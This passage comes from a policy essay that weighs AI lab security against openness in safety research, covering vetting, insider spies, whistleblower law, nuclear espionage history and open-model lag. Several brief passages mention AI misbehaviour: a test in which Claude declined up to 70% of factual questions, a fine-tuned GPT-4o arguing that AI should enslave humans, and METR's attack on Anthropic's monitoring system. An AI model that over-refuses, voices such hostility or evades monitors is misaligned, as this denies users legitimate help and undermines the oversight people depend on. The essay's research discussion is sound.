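Nationality rules also fit real cases badly. Peter Williams, who stole software exploits that ended up with a Russian broker, was Australian, and Australians don't need an ATAS certificate. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in the Washington Post story *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, is a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. American export rules do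 not treat green card holders as foreign persons, so a ban based on those rules would not have applied to him.

A check on his outside ties might have raised questions. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the Post reports that he was a part-time partner in a venture fund that promoted technology in the Middle East, and the Justice Department alleged that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. He has not been convicted, and many honest engineers invest in the region they come from. A reviewer could reasonably have asked him about the fund and still hired him.

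Just Security recommends grading checks by access and paying attention to conduct:

| Access | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of biological and hacking abilities | Regular travel, continuing contacts and business ties in certain countries |
| Ability to move weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire covering foreign influence and finances, followed by continuous vetting |

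Mara would need only the first check for most of her fellowship, and the second once she tested an unreleased model for dangerous biology. The third would apply to very few outside researchers, because almost none can move weights. This seems much better than vetting every fellow as if they held the weights, and it fits the base-rate arithmetic.

Nationality would still matter in some safety work. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. A test of whether a model can help with weapons might produce controlled information, and US policy under the arms export rules is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects companies to keep such employees out of certain weapons tests but still give them access to the models. A Chinese researcher who is among the best in the field at testing for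 biological risks could then have no lawful way to run some of those tests at an American company.

### People who turn later

A check at hiring comes too early to catch someone like Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its files in May 2022. American intelligence agencies have had the same problem with people they investigated far more thoroughly. Pistillo and colleagues list several, including Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

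Hanssen passed the FBI's vetting, joined in 1976, and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union about three years later. He was arrested in 2001. Montes was already working with Cuban intelligence when she passed her agency's vetting and joined it in 1985, and she later passed a polygraph test.

Companies can repeat their vetting checks. The American government now vets cleared staff continuously, using automatic alerts about problems such as arrests and financial trouble. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that people in the most sensitive jobs should also take compulsory holidays, so that a colleague covering their work may notice something odd. They still consider planted operatives difficult to detect, even with strict controls.

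Repeating a check also flags more honest people. If a check wrongly flags 5% of honest people each year, and its errors are independent from year to year, about 23% of honest staff will be flagged at least once in five years. A company that uses continuous vetting therefore needs a quick and private way to clear people.

The companies are hiring people to do this work. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, according to figures Ma cites from a workforce data firm. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000, so one of these employees could cost as much as a small nonprofit's entire security budget.

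Reports from colleagues cost less than formal vetting, and colleagues know more about each other than any database records. In 1996 a colleague of Montes told a security officer that she might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, learned nothing and filed a record. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the interview and called the bureau, which arrested her in 2001. The colleague's suspicion was worth recording even though it was not enough to act on in 1996.

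Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that a colleague might notice a new relationship moving unusually fast, or a new friend who keeps asking about sensitive work, wants introductions to influential people and encourages secrecy. He also warned that the person involved may already be too attached to listen. Because these signs are behaviours, people can report them without guessing at anyone's loyalty from their nationality. Many new romances and friendships would show at least one of the signs, though, so a report should lead to a conversation before an investigation.

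The person under pressure is often the best source of a warning. A fellow whose parents have been visited by the police, or who owes money to people who could exploit the debt, may want to tell someone but fear losing their place or visa. Organisations can make reporting easier by promising in writing that a prompt report will not by itself end a fellowship, and by paying for an hour with an immigration lawyer. They could also move the fellow to less sensitive work for a few months on full pay. An emergency loan of $5,000 is small compared with a counterintelligence salary, and it might remove the reason to accept a stranger's money.

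Careless vetting can discourage staff from seeking help. Clearance investigations look at debt and mental health treatment, which can both affect how vulnerable someone is to pressure, but staff who expect a counselling appointment to count against them may stop going. Whoever offers support should therefore not also decide on access, and should explain at the start which facts they would have to pass on.

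## What openness gives safety research and how to weigh it against leaks

Screening, access limits and publication reviews all discourage some research. They make sense only if the leaks they prevent would do more harm than the lost research would do good, and nobody has good estimates of either. The evidence for the benefits of openness is somewhat better than the evidence for leaks. But the evidence for openness comes mostly from individual cases, which show that a benefit exists but not how common it is.

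### What outsiders contribute

Outside researchers sometimes find faults that a company has missed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a small set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time. Some of these answers were arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

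Betley's team needed only a customer account for this, so OpenAI didn't have to trust them with weights or unpublished methods. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in 2026 required far more trust.

Openness also lets people correct each other's results. Schaeffer and colleagues could trace the scoring error in a maths test because the code was public, and the researchers who caught Baidu's ERNIE reciting test questions relied on a model they could run as they liked. Private tests and closed models presumably contain similar errors, but few people outside the companies can find them.

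Published safety findings can also reach other developers. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers followed up Betley's result and identified a pattern of internal activity linked to the bad behaviour. They found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model. Because they published this, a developer in Paris or Hangzhou can try the same remedy. Companies rarely describe their safety training in detail, so it is hard to tell whether any other developer has done so.

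New researchers learn things from open communities that they can't learn from papers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum essay on the early atomic spies, discusses "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Students acquire it by watching a senior researcher react to their ideas, and spies struggle to steal it because nobody has written it down. Fellowships pass on this taste, but a fellow who joins a rival takes it with them. Many of Anthropic's past fellows went on to join the company, which suggests that the training works, although some of them would probably have entered the field anyway.

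Even rival companies can find weaknesses in each other's models without sharing weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with neither handing over weights, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

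Governments have cooperated on a larger scale. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list includes China but not the United States. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so the report is evidence that rivals can agree on facts, which is much easier than agreeing on limits.

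### Protecting whistleblowers and testers

Company staff can warn the public about dangers that outsiders would never see. When the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon claimed that Chinese spies were working at AI companies, he revealed no training method. A rule against such statements would protect a company's reputation more than its secrets. But outsiders couldn't check his claim. A convincing warning usually needs details, and some of them may be secret.

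American law lets insiders report some dangers without publishing the evidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't help when the dangerous activity is legal, as a reckless training run may well be.

California went further in September 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employees don't have to show that the company broke a law. But the protection covers only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Mara, the invented fellow, would have to rely on more general laws,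 and so would anyone who went to a newspaper.

Testers have another legal problem, because their work can look like an attack. Companies usually forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to try. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose that companies accept standard flaw reports from outsiders and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. They also want reports to reach other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

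The best argument for these proposals is that they would give testers independence. A company that picks its own testers can stop inviting the ones who embarrass it, and even METR depends on access that companies can withdraw. A spy could pose as a tester but would gain little from legal protection, because it gives no access beyond what an ordinary customer already has.

Publishing flaws carries a larger risk. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Published fixes have always given attackers hints, but attackers now need less skill to use them. Testers should therefore wait to publish details until users have the fix, not just until the company has written it.

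### Lead time and safety

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy is largely a safety argument. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a country one to two years ahead has a reasonable margin to make powerful AI safe, while a country one to two months ahead has none. The country with the longer lead could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the most dangerous point. Leaks shorten that lead and undermine export controls. By his estimate, the controls might raise Chinese companies' computing costs threefold, while stolen methods could be worth a tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

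He also thinks companies can protect these secrets. Probably only dozens of people at a company need the details of any given breakthrough, so the company could watch them closely without treating the whole research community as suspects. He expects that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a government crackdown in the middle of an arms race.

His worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival far behind could use the copy to improve its own models, and might skip safety precautions to get ahead. If such a model is close to being built, the average harm from past leaks is of little use for estimating the harm a new one could do.

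Seven years earlier, Bostrom had reached a more mixed conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that its long-term value depends partly on whose interests count. People alive now gain if AI arrives sooner, because they may not live to see it otherwise. For the many people who might live later, a good transition to AI matters much more than an early one.

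Bostrom also argued that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good for both groups, but that openness about source code and science could tighten the race until a developer can't win if it uses any safety method that slows it down.

The harm from leaks and the benefit of shared safety research can be compared in months. Suppose the leading developer is *L* months ahead and its safety precautions take *d* months. It can complete them without losing its lead only if *L* > *d*. If leaks shorten the lead by *g* months and shared safety research shortens the precautions by *b* months, the condition becomes *L* − *g* > *d* − *b*.

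If the leader is six months ahead and its precautions take four months, it has two months to spare. A leak that lets rivals catch up by three months leaves it one month short. If a published safety method then cuts the precautions by two months, the leader has one month to spare. By this measure, an open activity helps if it saves more months of safety work than it takes off the lead.

The arithmetic leaves out hostility between rivals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are close in the race. A later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also finds that hostility increases danger, but that a close race can sometimes be safer, because a rival that is hopelessly far behind may take any risk to catch up. The essay concludes that spying probably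 increases the danger overall, since it makes rivals more hostile as well as narrowing the gap between them.

Aschenbrenner and Bostrom disagree less about safety research than their reputations might suggest. Both would usually accept a paper that exposes a fault in a model. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

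### The American rule on open research

The US government has treated basic research as open by default since September 1985, when the Reagan administration issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as NSDD-189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the policy, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and agencies should decide whether classification is needed before they award the grant.

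The policy drew on a 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences. Its panel concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a significant amount of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication. The directive warned that this could change as government, universities and industry worked more closely together, as they do in AI safety research.

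NSDD-189 has never protected everything researchers share. It excludes proprietary research, including a company's unpublished methods, and allows any restriction that a statute provides for. Soon after the directive was issued, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

The principle still stands, but lawmakers and officials have narrowed who can take part:

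- **August 2025:** The Pentagon reaffirmed NSDD-189. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, it told its staff to avoid publication reviews and export restrictions on fundamental research unless the law requires them.
- **December 2025:** The defence law for 2026 extended limits on research with certain foreign institutions, as AAU, the Association of American Universities, reports. The previous year's law had already barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a government list. Universities did keep a further bill, the SAFE Research Act, out of the final text, according to APLU's *Washington Update* (2026).
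- **January 2026:** The Pentagon banned research awards to listed Chinese military companies and announced automated vetting, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Separate guidance from the Department of War says that co-authorship alone is not a sufficient reason to deny funding.
- **August 2026:** The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for continuous monitoring of some funded projects, and for more counterintelligence support to research centres outside government. On the day of its release, the Pentagon asked 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties, as reported in Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

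The counterintelligence support could help a nonprofit evaluator that can't afford its own. NSDD-189 does little for most of the safety field, which relies on private money. If Mara's fellowship is privately funded and a company gives her access to a model, her right to publish depends on the contract she signs.

### How much time spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous case for judging how much stolen research helps. Soviet researchers learned from a New York Times article in 1940 how far Western work had advanced, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Spies soon supplied much more. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on the implosion method that detonates a plutonium bomb.

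Spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviets tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949.

Holloway thought that spying saved Soviet scientists two to three years, since they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time. Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything the spies sent, partly because it could have been American disinformation.

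American officials were wrong by much more. Houghton writes in a doctoral dissertation that they had expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, almost four years too late. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how choices about diplomacy and demobilisation depended on such forecasts. If Holloway is right, spying explains only part of the officials' error, and their forecast would have been a year or two off even without it, because the Americans also underestimated Soviet science.

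The historians differ mainly because nobody can observe a Soviet programme without spies. Holloway's figure appears to be an informed guess, not a calculation. Gordin asks a slightly different question, which is how much time the Soviets still saved after all the checking, and he accepts that the stolen designs spared them a lot of uncertainty. Two separate spies supplied the same plutonium design, which reassured scientists who had reason to fear execution if the test failed. A saving of around two years seems most likely, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one.

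Even if spies sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, that may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the bomb would deter the United States. Without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

Open publication helped the Soviet atomic programme as well. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and spies filled in what the Americans had left out. The two sources were more useful together than either was alone, and an AI company's rivals could combine leaked details with published papers in the same way.

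#### Where secrecy worked and where it failed

The strongest nuclear argument for secrecy comes from research on graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, after much persuasion, kept the result secret. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made an incorrect measurement and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. The Germans had no published figure to check it against, so they turned to heavy water. Withholding Fermi's result clearly did some good, though Aschenbrenner's belief that this ultimately doomed the German programme is probably too strong, since the programme also lacked money and industrial support.

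Heavy security was much less effective against insiders. Officers at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies there, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). Fewer than 0.1% of the project's staff were Soviet spies, and investigators found the most important ones by decrypting Soviet cables after the war.

The Western allies had bought up the best uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium bomb design helped the Soviets manage without it. A leaked method that saves computing power could weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

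Atomic espionage differs from AI theft in other ways. A stolen bomb design still needed years of industrial work, while stolen weights are a finished product. But a bomb design from 1945 was still worth copying in 1949, and few AI methods would keep their value for four years. The atomic spies also acted mainly out of ideology, whereas the accused in the AI cases mostly wanted jobs or money.

The greatest difference is who suffers from a rival's mistakes. Bothe's error helped everyone who feared a German bomb. If a rival AI developer wrongly believes that its model is safe, that mistake could harm people everywhere. Publishing would then be better than staying silent as Fermi did, because a published result might correct the error in time.

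### What a leak adds when open models are months behind

A thief gains only what wasn't already available. Anyone can download open-weight models, so the lag between the best of them and the best closed models is a rough measure of what stolen weights would add.

Several studies have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open models took to match earlier closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index of many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on eight private and nine public tests, and was published with its data and code so that others could check them.

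| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open models trail the best released model by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If that lag holds, someone who stole the released model's weights would have about four months before anyone could download an equally good model. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead. A thief who took Mythos Preview on the first day of Anthropic's six weeks of internal use would have gained those six weeks as well, for a total of about five and a half months.

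The true lag may be closer to the longer estimates in the table, because contamination of the public tests could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. But the private tests might also measure harder skills.

A short lag between closed and open-weight models is also weak evidence that leaks are harmless. Open-weight developers may be keeping up partly because they copy closed models' answers, as Anthropic alleges, or use methods that leaked without anyone noticing. If so, better security would lengthen the lag and make each stolen model worth more. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The lag today is far shorter, but he could reply that the companies haven't kept their secrets.

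How much a rival gains from a stolen method depends mostly on its own researchers. Many of the best AI researchers work outside the leading American companies and read the same papers as everyone else. A capable team may need only a hint that an idea works, while a weak one may need the full code and someone to explain it. The weak team has more to learn from a leak but will probably make worse use of it.

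The lag measures how long a thief's advantage would last, but a thief can still do a lot of damage in a few months. A state that obtained a much better hacking model could use it against hospitals or power companies before they had defences against it.

### Five activities compared

The expected loss from an activity is the chance of a leak, *p*, multiplied by the thief's gain from it, *g*. If the loss and the benefit, *b*, are both measured in months, as in the earlier arithmetic, the activity is worthwhile when *b* > *p* × *g*. A safeguard is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the safety benefit it destroys plus its own cost.

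An asterisk in the table marks a judgement that has no direct data behind it.

| Activity | Likelihood of a leak | Added gain to a thief | Safety benefit | Main safeguard and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Certain, by design | Small for a fault or a fix; possibly large if it improves models* | High when others can use it* | Technical review; a few days* |
| Sharing a draft | Low for each reader* | Usually small* | Moderate; readers catch errors* | Removing company details; minutes |
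| Hosting a fellow | Low* | Small without internal access* | High; many fellows stay in the field | Access limited to one project; some lost learning* |
| Granting white-box access | Low with output limits, higher without* | Months of progress, or a dangerous model | High for questions about hidden knowledge* | Running code on company servers; slower, narrower research |
| Posting test items | Certain, by design | Higher scores, little new ability | Moderate; outsiders find mistakes | Holding back half; twice as many questions |

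Most of the asterisks are in the two columns that matter most for security. The ratings there are inferred from what each activity exposes, because there is no count of how many drafts or fellowships have led to a leak and no public measurement of what a rival gained from one.

Publishing a method is certain to disclose it, so the decision should depend only on what the paper contains. Betley's paper gave other developers a warning and contained almost nothing that would make a model more capable. Papers like that should be published promptly. A paper on a method like RLHF needs more thought, since it could save a rival months of work. One compromise is to publish the safety result first and the details of efficient training a few months later, when they have lost some of their value. Someone who understands the technique should review the paper.

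Suppose each of the ten outside readers of Mara's draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it to a rival, so the total chance of a leak is about 1%. If the draft contained a technique that would save the rival two months, the expected loss would be about 15 hours of progress, and most safety drafts contain no such technique. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a leak would have to be many times higher to justify no longer asking for comments. The mentor's remark about an unreleased model is still worth deleting, because the readers don't need it and removing it takes a few seconds.

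**Hosting a fellow.** A fellow who uses public models and works on one project can give away little more than a well-informed customer could. The exposure comes from the activities around the project, such as the opening pitch session. Mentors could pitch only problems they would be willing to describe in a blog post. That would take an afternoon of preparation and perhaps rule out a few good projects. Excluding fellows by nationality would do far more harm, for the reasons the China Initiative made clear.

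**Granting white-box access** is the hardest case, because the answer depends on the model. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of leading to the theft of weights that would put a rival four months ahead. The expected loss is 0.04 months, or about 1.2 days. Secure remote access might reduce that loss by 90%, or about 1.1 days, but it might also reduce the project's benefit by a third. Secure remote access would then be worthwhile only if the project would otherwise save less than 3.3 days of safety work.

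For a model that could automate AI research, the theft might advance a rival by 24 months instead of four. Remote access would then prevent an expected loss of 6.6 days, which would make it worthwhile for any project that saves less than about 20 days. So a company has good reason to be generous with access to an older model and strict with access to its newest one. The calculation counts only lost lead time. The danger of a terrorist or hostile state using stolen weights is another reason to be strict.

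**Posting test items.** A developer who trains on leaked test questions raises its score but barely improves its model, so months are the wrong unit for measuring the harm. The people harmed are those who rely on the score, and keeping half of the questions private limits that harm. A small organisation that can't write twice as many questions might do better to publish a test after its last use.

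Organisations could collect some of the missing data at little expense. A fellowship could record for a year how often outside comments changed a draft's conclusions and how often strangers made odd requests. Companies could also plant altered details, as RAND recommends, in the material they share with outsiders. A year of such records from ten organisations would be more than anyone has published so far, though it would miss the most careful spies.
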